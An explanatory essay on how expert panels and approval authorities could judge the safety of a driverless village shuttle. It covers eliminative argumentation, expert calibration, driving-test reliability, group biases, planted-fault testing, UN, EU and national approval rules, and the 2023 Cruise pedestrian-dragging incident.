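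At 100,000 trips a day, the simulation takes a month. Passing it supports the claim that the shuttle fails to yield at most once in a million trips, or about once in 90 years at 30 trips a day. But that figure applies only to the simulated route. After sixty matching scenes on the track, the simulator could still be wrong in nearly 5% of scenes, and errors that common could easily hide a failure far more frequent than one in a million. Ruling this out would take about 3 million matching scenes, or more than 8,000 years at one a day, so the panel also has to judge whether the simulator is wrong in ways that matter.

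The rule can also reject good shuttles. A shuttle that fails once in 10 million trips, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million. If the panel instead allowed one failure in 4.74 million trips, it would support the same limit and reduce the chance of rejecting this shuttle to 8%. The panel might then have to certify a shuttle that it had watched fail to yield to a pedestrian, so it should decide before the first trip whether it could accept this.

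## What an expert's conviction is worth

The Austrian proposal lets a panel sign if it is convinced that the village shuttle is safe, whether it has dealt with every reason for doubt it could find or simply stopped worrying after watching the shuttle drive well for three months. Both panels may be equally convinced, but the second is relying on the shuttle's record, much as people trusted the Nimrod aircraft because it had flown for 30 years.

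An outsider who has to rely on the panel's signature can check its reasons and can also ask how often the panel is right when it feels sure.

### Removing doubts one at a time

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) laid the groundwork for eliminative argumentation, a method of checking reasons. The method builds on an idea Francis Bacon published in 1620, that confidence in a claim grows as people identify specific reasons to doubt it (defeaters) and show that those reasons don't hold. A test that eliminates no defeater adds no confidence, however well the system does in it.

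Suppose the claim is that the shuttle stops for any child who steps onto the school crossing while it is in service. The evidence is 400 tests, most of them simulated, in which it always stopped. The panel raises three defeaters:

- **The shuttle may not detect a child in a white coat against snow.** This is a rebutting defeater, because the claim is false if it holds. The 400 tests included no snow, so the panel stages the scene on the track, and the shuttle fails. The maker retrains the network. The new version passes the same scene, 30 variants of it and all 400 earlier tests, and the panel considers the doubt eliminated.
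- **Some of the repeated tests may have used the old software.** This is an undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence. A panel member compares the version number in every log with the one in the vehicle. They all match, so this doubt is gone too.
- **The simulator may not reproduce low sun on a wet road.** This is an undercutting defeater. It accepts that the shuttle stopped in the simulator but denies that this is a reason to expect the same on the road. The panel can't order low sun for the track. The right conditions occur on two mornings during the examination, and the shuttle stops both times, which is far too little evidence to settle the matter.

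Goodenough and colleagues think that when a defeater can't be eliminated, the only options are to fix the system or change the claim. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, for example, its makers can claim that it works reliably above freezing. The shuttle's maker could add a radar, which glare doesn't affect, but the panel would then have to test a different system. Or the operator could keep the shuttle in its depot whenever the road is wet and the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon.

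Under the narrower claim, the village loses some winter services, possibly including the school run. The claim also adds a new defeater, because someone now has to know when the road is wet. The shuttle can calculate the sun's height from the date and time, but detecting a wet road requires a sensor or a person who checks every morning.

### Why two out of three is not 67%

Before anyone narrows the claim, the panel has eliminated two of the three defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 2/3 and call it a Baconian probability. The fraction doesn't mean the claim has a 67% chance of being true.

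They explain the difference with a program made of four blocks of code. Each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error that any run through the block would reveal. Before any testing, the program's chance of having no such error is 0.999⁴, or 99.6%. One successful run through three of the blocks raises this to 99.9%, a gain of only 0.3 percentage points. The Baconian score rises from 0/4 to 3/4, because the run removes three of the four reasons for doubt.

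But the score depends on how people divide the doubts. The program has two routes through its code, and the run covered one, so someone who lists a doubt for each route would score the same run as 1/2. Goodenough and colleagues accept that such scores can't be compared between arguments.

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objects to doing any arithmetic with the scores. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Bacon's idea, ordered the tests for a hypothesis by importance and had each test include the conditions of the earlier ones, so passing the fourth test meant passing the first three as well. Cohen's number was a rank, and ranks can't be added. Counting eliminated defeaters also treats them all as equally important.

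A maker could exploit this by listing doubts that are easy to dismiss, such as whether the indicators flash at the right speed. Listing and dismissing 20 of them would raise the shuttle's score from 2/3 to 22/23 without making it any safer in low sun. According to Graydon, the method's developers answered that nobody would list trivial doubts, just as nobody lists trivial hazards. That is too trusting of a company that wants a certificate. Their other advice, to look at the doubts that remain, is better because low sun would still be among them.

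### The doubts nobody has raised

The more serious objection is that nobody can count the doubts that no one has thought of. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt", but a panel that thinks of few doubts can reach that state quickly.

Goodenough and colleagues conceded in 2012 that people will never identify every defeater, just as a hazard analysis is unlikely to find every hazard, and that the best anyone can do is to identify as many as is reasonable and practicable. *Eliminative Induction*, a later paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, likewise distinguishes total confidence, which means that all the identified doubts are gone, from the probability that the claim is true.

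This reply is honest, but a panel must still decide when its list is long enough. In the fully developed method, the person writing the argument marks a branch "assumed OK" when, in a phrase Graydon quotes, "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". This is the Austrian stopping rule on a smaller scale, since people stop when they are convinced. The advantage is that the mark applies to a particular point in the argument. For example, a farmer who reads that the panel assumed its list of road users was complete can reply that the list omits cattle.

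Checklists may help too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the doubts that appear in published safety cases into types, although it leaves trials with users to future work. Such a list would remind a panel of doubts that people have had about other systems, but it probably wouldn't have led the panel to consider decorated cattle.

### A file of doubts and answers

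In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, users first build an argument that the system is safe and then attack that argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that the attack guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports one's existing beliefs.

Anyone reviewing the case can attach a doubt to any part of it. The claim affected then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. The case can't be closed until someone has dealt with the doubt in one of three ways:

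- They refute it. The doubt and the answer stay in the file, so the next assessor who has the same worry can read why it was unfounded.
- They confirm it. The case has to change, and perhaps the system too.
- They accept it as a residual risk, with a written justification that covers both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Goodenough and colleagues' two options didn't include accepting a risk. A panel might reasonably accept the risk that a stone could crack a camera housing on the shuttle, if the shuttle detects the damage and stops. The panel would struggle to justify accepting the risk from low sun at the school crossing, because the glare returns every winter and a mistake could kill a child.

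Challengers can also doubt an answer. If the maker adds the radar and says that low sun no longer matters, a challenger might object that the radar may not distinguish a small child from the metal railing beside the crossing. The question of low sun is then open again until someone answers this objection.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electric light to show how a doubt can improve an argument. An electrician argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. A reviewer objects that they work now but may soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-life one, but the objection still applies to the switch and wiring. The electrician therefore has to rewrite the argument to say how long the light should last. The shuttle's panel could similarly find that it had tested only clean, new cameras, although the certificate runs for three winters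 of road salt.

Assurance 2.0 can also quantify confidence. By default, the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. If the shuttle's safety rests on 20 claims and the panel is 99% sure of each, the total doubt is 20%. A panel that feels nearly certain of each claim may therefore have much less reason to be certain that the shuttle is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues use these sums to see where a case needs more work, but base the verdict on the argument.

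*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI systems and proposes how to decide which defeaters to tackle first. The order would matter to a panel that has the maker's simulator for only a week.

Someone still has to find the doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues compare that search to hazard analysis and leave it to a separate document. Challengers could do the searching, and the file would preserve what they found. An outsider could also see from the file whether a panel's conviction rests on 60 serious doubts with good answers or on six shallow doubts.

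Many of the answers in the file will still rest on an expert's opinion, for example that 30 variants of the white coat are enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes an example in which defeaters target an assessor's own judgement. The obvious defeater is that the assessor is often wrong, and the way to answer it is to check the assessor's record.

### When intuition deserves trust

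Daniel Kahneman became known for documenting errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who often decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Both conditions hold for experienced nurses who sense that a premature baby has an infection before the tests confirm it. People who predict the prices of individual shares don't meet both conditions, however experienced they are, because those prices have too little regularity to learn.

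Kahneman and Klein also conclude that people's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether they are right. A rule that ends testing when the experts are convinced depends on that confidence.

Challengers make two kinds of judgement and get very different feedback on each. When a challenger suspects that a grey coat at dusk will make the shuttle fail, they can test it and find out within minutes. Someone who tests hundreds of such suspicions a year can become good at predicting failures, at least for systems of a similar design.

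Experts get almost no feedback on their judgement that nothing serious is left to find. Suppose the limit is one failure to yield per million trips, and a shuttle fails ten times as often as that. At 30 trips a day, it has a 58% chance of completing five years, or 54,750 trips, without a single failure to yield. A panel that wrongly approved it would probably spend those years believing it had been right. A panel that rejects a safe shuttle never learns of its mistake, because the shuttle doesn't run.

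The maker may also have replaced the software several times by then, so the challengers can't tell which of their judgements the record confirms. A hundred similar shuttles that were ten times too dangerous would have about 55 failures between them in five years. Challengers could learn from these failures if operators reported them and somebody passed the reports to the original panels.

Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be expert in some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging a company's unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Challengers' skills are probably uneven too. Their suspicion that a system is unsafe deserves more trust than their assurance that it is safe, but the sign-off depends on that assurance.

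### Failure rates too low to judge

The problem gets worse as the permitted failure rate falls. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could justify a claim of extreme reliability before a system went into use. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the question arose from requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

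Their argument starts with what testing can show somebody who has no prior opinion. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. A panel that has watched the shuttle make 3,000 trips without a failure can therefore give it an even chance of making another 3,000 trips, or 100 days' worth, without one. The shuttle's chance of making a million more trips without a failure is 0.3%.

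If a panel is convinced of much more than this, most of its conviction must come from what its members already believed. They may believe that the maker is competent, the design is sound or similar systems have done well. Littlewood and Strigini considered such informal arguments from good engineering practice, along with models of how reliability grows as faults are repaired and models that calculate a system's reliability from its parts. They concluded that none of these could usually demonstrate extreme reliability, and that combining them would raise the level people can justify, but not by enough.

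An expert's belief that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours adds very little evidence, though it may be right. No engineer has lived long enough to see which systems meet that standard and learn what they have in common.

The shuttle's limit is far less demanding than the rate that Littlewood and Strigini discussed. If a trip takes 20 minutes, one failure in a million trips is about three in a million hours, or 3,000 times their rate. Failures that rare are still beyond any challenger's experience of a single vehicle. Judgement is more reliable for quantities that people can check, such as the share of a document's defects that software inspectors have found.

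### Experts tested on questions with known answers

The Classical Model, a procedure developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, measures how well experts judge uncertain quantities. Each expert gives a range for every question, typically one that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Some questions are included only to test the experts, and the organisers already know the answers to these or soon will.

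The procedure scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is whether the true values fall inside and outside the expert's ranges as often as they should. It also scores how informative the ranges are, because otherwise an expert could do well by saying that everything lies between 0% and 100%. The experts with the best scores get the most weight in the combined answer.

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015, with 320 experts in all. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, although the questions came from their own fields. An authority that takes a respected specialist's stated uncertainty at face value will therefore usually misjudge how uncertain it should be.

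In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by their performance on test questions did better than weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies. That comparison favors performance weighting, because the same questions set the weights and judged the result. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and used the rest for scoring, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines accuracy and informativeness.

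For the shuttle, an authority could take ten questions from the records of a similar service in another valley. One might be how many of 1,000 approaches to a cyclist at dusk ended in late braking. If only four of a challenger's ten ranges contain the true value, the authority should give that challenger's estimates little weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts.

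The weights are most useful for numbers the panel has to supply, such as the prior confidence in a conservative Bayesian calculation. They should never be used to decide whose objections count. A farmer who is bad at estimating percentages may still be the only person who knows that a particular bend ices over. Good scores on questions about late braking, which happens often enough to measure, don't show that an expert can judge a rate of one in a million.

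### Learners who took the driving test twice

A measurement should give about the same result when repeated. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory checked this for the driving test at 20 test centres in November and December 1998. Baughan and Simpson (1999) reported in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* that the test's reliability was "rather low".

*Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton, 2001) reports on 366 learners who volunteered to take the driving test twice within a few days. Neither the learner nor the second examiner knew the first result until the second test was over.

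| | Passed second test | Failed second test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 |

Only 64% of the learners got the same result on both tests. With these pass rates, 52% would have done so if the two results had been unrelated. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

The examiners were probably not the main cause, because two examiners sitting in the same car agreed very closely on the result. Baughan and Sexton think that many learners take the test when they can only just pass on a good day. A single serious fault means failure. If a learner makes an average of one per test, and the faults occur at random, the chance of making none is e⁻¹, or 37%. Two tests of that learner would then give the same result 53% of the time (0.37² + 0.63²), even with perfect examiners. Agreement rises to 90% for learners who average three serious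 faults, because they nearly always fail.

If five challengers watch the same 200 tests and reach the same verdict, that shows they interpret tests alike, but a different 200 tests might have led all five to the opposite verdict. If a full examination of the shuttle exposes one serious failure on average, two equally skilled panels that design their own tests would agree only about half the time. An authority that wants to know how far to trust its panels should occasionally have a second panel examine the same system without seeing the first one's tests or verdict.

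Baughan and Sexton suggest longer tests, or tests that also count less serious but more frequent faults. Britain began counting minor faults in May 1999 but set the limit at 16, which was so high that fewer than one candidate in 200 failed because of it.

Baughan and Sexton also compared the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents those drivers reported in their first six months. Men with many minor faults had no more accidents than other men, and for women the link was weak. But drivers with many faults drove less, and less often in the dark. After allowing for this and for age, more faults did go with more accidents. A shuttle runs to a timetable and can't cut its driving in this way, so its hesitations and late braking in tests may be a better warning of accidents than a learner's. This is an inference from people to machines, and a panel would have to check it against the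 shuttle's record in service.

An unreliable test can still be useful. Baughan and Sexton argue that the driving test's main function is to make learners practise before they take it. Expecting a hostile panel could likewise make a shuttle's maker prepare, even if the panel's verdict were partly luck.

### When the experts sit in one room

People who judge well on their own may do worse in a group. Most of the classic experiments on this used students and simple tasks, so they show which effects a panel should guard against, but not how large those effects would be among specialists.

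The first figure people hear can pull their own estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 article, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and then asking people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. If the shuttle's maker opens the first meeting with a slide promising one failure in ten million trips, that figure could anchor the panel's estimates too, and the panel has much more reason to think it relevant than a number from a wheel.

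The members should therefore write down private estimates before they see the maker's figures or hear one another's. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland several times. When the students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. A panel that tests until it is convinced could likewise stop because its members have grown more confident without becoming more accurate. The members still need to pool what they know, so after the first estimates they can discuss their reasons and then privately write down a second set.

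Members may also defer to a majority, or to the most eminent professor present. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, each participant said which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors in about 37% of such trials, though people who answered alone almost never made the mistake. When one actor gave the correct answer, participants went along with the others only about a quarter as often.

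That last result is a good argument for written dissent. If one member writes down a worry about the school crossing before the vote, others who share it are more likely to say so. The panel could record the worry as a defeater, which would keep the case open until someone answered it or accepted the risk, even if the other four members were convinced. But this would let one stubborn member block a good shuttle indefinitely, so the panel needs to decide in advance who may accept a remaining risk over an objection, and that person should sign the reason for accepting it.

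Money already spent on a project creates pressure to approve it. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running a company that could build a plane invisible to radar, although a competitor already had a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 people would have paid to finish it, but only 10 of 60 would have paid for such a plane when the company hadn't started. By the time the shuttle's panel votes, the village may have built the stops and the panel may have spent six months examining the shuttle. Writing the stopping rule before the first test helps, because nobody has yet spent money or time that could sway their judgment.

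Kahneman and Klein describe another safeguard, the premortem. Before the panel signs, each member imagines that the shuttle has killed someone within a year and takes two minutes to write down how it happened. This makes raising doubts part of the job when they are least welcome. The panel loses very little time if the exercise produces no new ideas.

Challengers also get tired, and bored when they find nothing. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images, a little like X-rays of luggage, for a particular kind of object. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A polished shuttle will give its challengers long runs of faultless tests, and they can easily overlook a slight delay in braking on the 190th.

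### Testing the panel with planted faults

Airports deal with this by having software occasionally add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then checking whether the screener reports it. Planted faults could keep a panel alert in the same way. The panel shouldn't know how many there are, or it may relax once it has found them all.

Planted faults can also measure conviction directly. Suppose the authority gives a panel several copies of the shuttle's software, some with one dangerous planted fault and some with no known fault. The panel examines each copy and says whether it is convinced. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend judging any piece of evidence by how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. They cite a measure devised by I. J. Good, of the Good–Turing estimator:

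log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim that the copy has no serious fault, and E is the panel's conviction. The table shows the ratio inside the brackets for three imaginary panels, and how each panel's conviction changes the confidence of an authority that starts out 50% or 80% sure that the shuttle has no serious fault.

| Sound copies that convince the panel | Faulty copies that convince it | Ratio | From 50% | From 80% |
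|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 81% |

All three panels could be equally sincere and equally sure. But the third panel's conviction is almost no evidence that the software is sound, because that panel trusts faulty software nearly as often as it trusts sound software.

Measuring the ratio takes a lot of work. If a panel correctly rejects all of five faulty copies, faulty software could still convince it up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. The panel would have to reject 29 faulty copies in a row to bring that limit below 10%. At 200 challenge tests per copy, that is 5,800 tests, not counting tests of the sound copies. Putting 20 faults into one copy takes much less work, but it doesn't show how often a system with one fault left would have convinced the panel.

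Old versions of the maker's software are a good source of realistic faults. A version that braked late for cyclists, for example, contains a real fault that somebody once missed. But the maker did eventually find it, so a panel's success with such faults is weaker evidence that it can find the ones everyone has missed so far.

An authority that certifies many systems could spread the work across examinations by hiding one or two faulty copies in each and pooling the results. After 30 examinations, it would have a fair idea of how reliable a panel's conviction usually is, but it would know much less about the judgment of the five people who signed off on this shuttle.

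## How approval authorities use expert assessors, and what appears after approval

The major approval systems rely on assessors, who examine a driving system on behalf of an approval authority or a body it designates. None of these systems leaves the decision to a panel of challengers. An assessor starts from the maker's evidence, checks whether it is sound and may run some tests. How closely this resembles expert challenge depends on which tests the assessor may choose and what ends the examination.

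### The UN rules of June 2026

The newest rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes standards for much of the world. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted two regulations with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

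Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for the global regulation, and three abstained, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The regulation has no force in a country until that country puts it into its own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each signatory should begin the process of adopting the rules, but may give written notice if it finds that it can't.

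Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet either. The United Nations (2026) sent countries the formal notice on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, reporting that it would take effect in roughly a month.

According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both regulations rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks), its safety case, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, took a more numerical approach. It includes a model of a human driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking, which anyone can use to calculate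 which crashes the car should avoid.

The new rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks the negotiations, summarises a proposed explanation under which this driver is a general concept and makers are expected to explain how they apply it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that the comparison is not enough without objective criteria.

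For example, the village shuttle's maker might assume that a careful driver passes the school at 30 km/h, then present 10,000 simulated runs in which the shuttle does as well as that driver. An assessor who thinks a careful driver would slow to 15 km/h beside a parked bus has to challenge that assumption, because checking the results would reveal nothing wrong.

It makes sense to leave the numbers open, because the same regulation has to cover village shuttles, city taxis and motorway lorries, and because a maker can tune a system to any fixed test. But with fewer numbers in the rules, an approval depends more on what the assessor knows.

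### Tests that check the maker's evidence

The UN rules call the assessor's own tests confirmatory tests. A guidance document will explain how to choose them, but UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules the vote on it for March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. Several proposals for the guidance text show how the drafters have approached how to choose the tests.

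In the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests may take place in simulation and may fall inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. For example, if the shuttle's operating domain excludes snow, an assessor could start a snowfall halfway along the simulated route and see whether the shuttle stops somewhere safe.

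*ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE International, comes closer to expert challenge. Assessors could identify situations missing from the maker's tests and ask for evidence about them. An assessor who noticed that the shuttle's file contained no winter scenes could ask about the child in the white coat. But the assessor and the maker would have to agree on how to run the tests, and any variations would have to be reasonable and compatible with the maker's testing tools. If the simulator renders snow badly, the maker could object that its tools can't handle the request, whereas a challenger would see that as a reason to stage the scene on a track.

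SAE also proposes dropping the word "trustworthy" and having confirmatory tests verify that the maker's testing is accurate. An assessor can check accuracy by repeating the maker's tests. Suppose the maker submits 10,000 simulated results, of which 2% are wrong. If the assessor repeats 50 at random, the chance of catching at least one wrong result is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). With 150 repeats, it is 95%. A modest number of checks can therefore expose a careless or dishonest maker. But repeating the maker's tests won't cover situations the maker left out, such as a child in a white coat.

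UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes a procedure for tests that the system appears to fail. The assessor sends the results to the maker, who runs the same tests. If the two sets of results agree, the maker develops a remedy and provides evidence for it. If they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on the next steps.

This works well when the assessor's equipment was at fault, but less well when the failure is intermittent. If the shuttle misses the child once in ten runs, a maker who repeats the test once has a 90% chance of seeing the shuttle pass. The maker would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. The guidance should set a minimum number of repeats and state that a later pass doesn't cancel a failure.

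### Who has to be competent

Regulation No. 185 has a clause on the competence of approval authorities. UNECE reports that Switzerland asked whether the clause also applied to authorities that receive an approval granted elsewhere, and the United Kingdom's representative explained that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Countries that apply a UN regulation generally have to accept one another's approvals under it. One country's authority could therefore approve the shuttle's driving system, and another country might have to accept that approval even if it employed no one able to judge the safety case. A maker could also apply to whichever authority it expected to be most lenient, much as factories in Gujarat could choose their own auditors before the reform.

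The European Commission's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) names ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence and impartiality of laboratories, as a possible aid to assessors. It would not require the maker, or an outside company that runs tests for it, to be accredited under that standard.

Assessors will also have to fill gaps in the regulation. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements with no provisions for assessing them. But an annex describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to UNECE. An assessor could therefore reasonably ask how the shuttle reacts to cattle, but would still need a farmer to explain that the cattle wear flowers and bells in September.

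### The European Union's rules

The EU has had its own rules since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover driverless vehicles on predefined routes, so the shuttle's maker could apply under them now. The Commission amended them with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment mainly concerns automated valet parking, for which it removed the limit on vehicle numbers.

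The assessment begins with documents. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes the authority's role as evaluating whether the maker's evidence is correct and complete. The maker hands over most of the file but may keep confidential analyses on its own premises, where assessors can inspect them. Assessors then spot-check whether the safety argument is logical, whether the maker has built the system as the argument describes, and whether its test plans cover enough scenarios.

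The maker has to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers would cause eight injuries in rear-end crashes and two to pedestrians, while the shuttle would cause one in rear-end crashes and four to pedestrians. The shuttle would meet the overall requirement because total injuries fall from ten to five, but it would fail the per-scenario requirement because pedestrian injuries double. The per-scenario requirement is a valuable protection for children outside the school, but the maker needs separate evidence for each scenario and will have the least for the rarest ones.

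The authority then tests the vehicle itself or leaves this to a technical service, a testing organisation that it has designated. The authority selects functions to test on a track and checks the vehicle's behaviour in real traffic. It may use scenarios from the regulation's list or devise others. It also has to inject faults into individual units and try scenarios that are critical for perception or decision-making. The regulation's examples include objects that are hard to detect, a lost connection and a missing remote operator.

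An assessor who suspected the white coat was a problem could therefore test it, which brings the EU rules fairly close to expert challenge. But the regulation requires only "a number of" such scenarios, so an assessor who tried two ordinary ones could meet the requirement as fully as one who spent a month looking for weaknesses. The only stopping rule is the authority's judgement that the evidence is good enough. This resembles the Austrian panel's need to be convinced, but without the panel's duty to challenge the system.

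Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, sets conditions for technical services. Their staff must have the skills, technical knowledge, training and experience for the work, and the service may not have helped to design or supply the vehicle. For driving systems, assessors must also be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the two car safety standards. Assessors who meet these conditions would be good safety engineers, but the team might still have no one who can examine a trained network. Makers usually choose and pay the technical service, so the law does less to make it financially independent of the maker than to keep it out of the vehicle's design.

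### Singapore, France, China and the United States

National systems differ a good deal in when outside experts become involved.

| Country | Who examines the system | What they examine | What allows the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The Land Transport Authority, with a university test centre | Driving on a closed circuit, then supervised trials | A pass at each stage |
| France | A qualified body that the state has approved | Safety files for the system and its route | The body's opinion on each file |
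| China | Experts and institutes working for the ministries | The test plan, then its results | Permission with conditions attached |
| United States | The maker | Compliance with federal standards | The maker's own declaration |

Singapore's stages resemble the Austrian gates. A vehicle has to pass a test on the circuit before it may use public roads with a safety operator, and only later does the authority let it run without one. The circuit can produce heavy tropical rain, so the authority can test a foreign system in weather its maker may have neglected. This is close to a challenge test, but the first stage checks basic competence, as a driving test does, and a maker can prepare for the conditions it knows the circuit offers. In July 2025, a shuttle on a fixed loop around a resort on the island of Sentosa began running without a safety officer on board.

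The French system would suit the village shuttle best, because it approves a whole transport service on a predefined route, including the road, the stops and the people who supervise remotely. Approved experts examine one file on the design, another before the service is set up on its route and a third before it opens. The organiser of the service, often a local transport authority, then decides whether to open it. Because the experts see the route as well as the vehicle, they have a good chance of asking about the icy bend. But they review a safety demonstration written by others, and no rule obliges them to try to break it. Whether they challenge it therefore depends on how conscientious they are, and complacent experts could repeat what the adviser on the Nimrod did.

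In China's pilot programme, which began in November 2023, experts review the test plan as well as the results. They can therefore add a scenario before the maker has spent its budget, but the maker also learns what to prepare for. The programme selected nine groups of companies in June 2024. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two car models, limited to named roads and to speeds of 50 km/h and 80 km/h. Both models need a person ready to take over, so approving them was a less demanding judgement than approving a driverless shuttle. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that China's national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

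The United States is furthest from expert challenge, because federal law lets companies sell a driving system without an outside examination. Amazon's Zoox asked NHTSA to exempt its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, from the standards it didn't meet, and in July 2026 the agency approved a limited commercial service. Tesla declared that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complied with the standards, and did not ask for an exemption. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that the agency had opened an investigation into how Tesla certified up to 1,000 of the cars.

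Stan explains that the dispute is about whether self-certification extends to a car without controls that the standards specify. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that can only drive themselves. The agency questioned Zoox before approval and Tesla after certification, but both cases concerned standards for the vehicle's equipment. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab needs no mirrors, that won't show whether its software can recognise a child in a white coat.

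Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of safety cases, by NHTSA or outside experts, so that they don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". In its December 2024 survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" that would check whether a driverless car detects people and objects as well as a human driver does. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary federal evaluation scheme. The agency is now updating its guidance, which will also be voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases and testing. It is taking comments until July 2027.

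### Audits at the company's request

Companies can also bring in outside experts when the law does not require it. Waymo, for example, has had the German certifier TÜV SÜD audit parts of its safety programme. Such an audit can give experts better access than a regulator gets, because the company wants the audit to succeed, and it can reveal procedures that are written down but not followed.

But the company chooses the auditor, sets the scope and decides what to publish. Auditors who check procedures against a standard also examine less than challengers do. They might confirm that the shuttle's maker records every near miss and assigns someone to investigate it, without putting a dummy in front of the shuttle. A company that wanted something closer to the Austrian proposal could give outside experts full access, let them choose the tests, and promise in advance to publish every failure.

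The robotaxi company Cruise commissioned an outside technical review after one of its cars seriously injured a woman. The engineering firm Exponent conducted the review and explained a weakness that had remained after the company's own testing and California's permit process.

### A pedestrian under a robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Less than two months earlier, California had allowed Cruise to charge fares throughout the city at any hour.

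Exponent found that the system had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. One of the cameras captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the system didn't detect that she was under the car. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed how they behaved after a crash.

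A challenger probably wouldn't have predicted the whole sequence, but a safety engineer could well have asked what the car does after it hits someone. A simple test is to put a dummy under the front of a stationary car and check that the car stays still.

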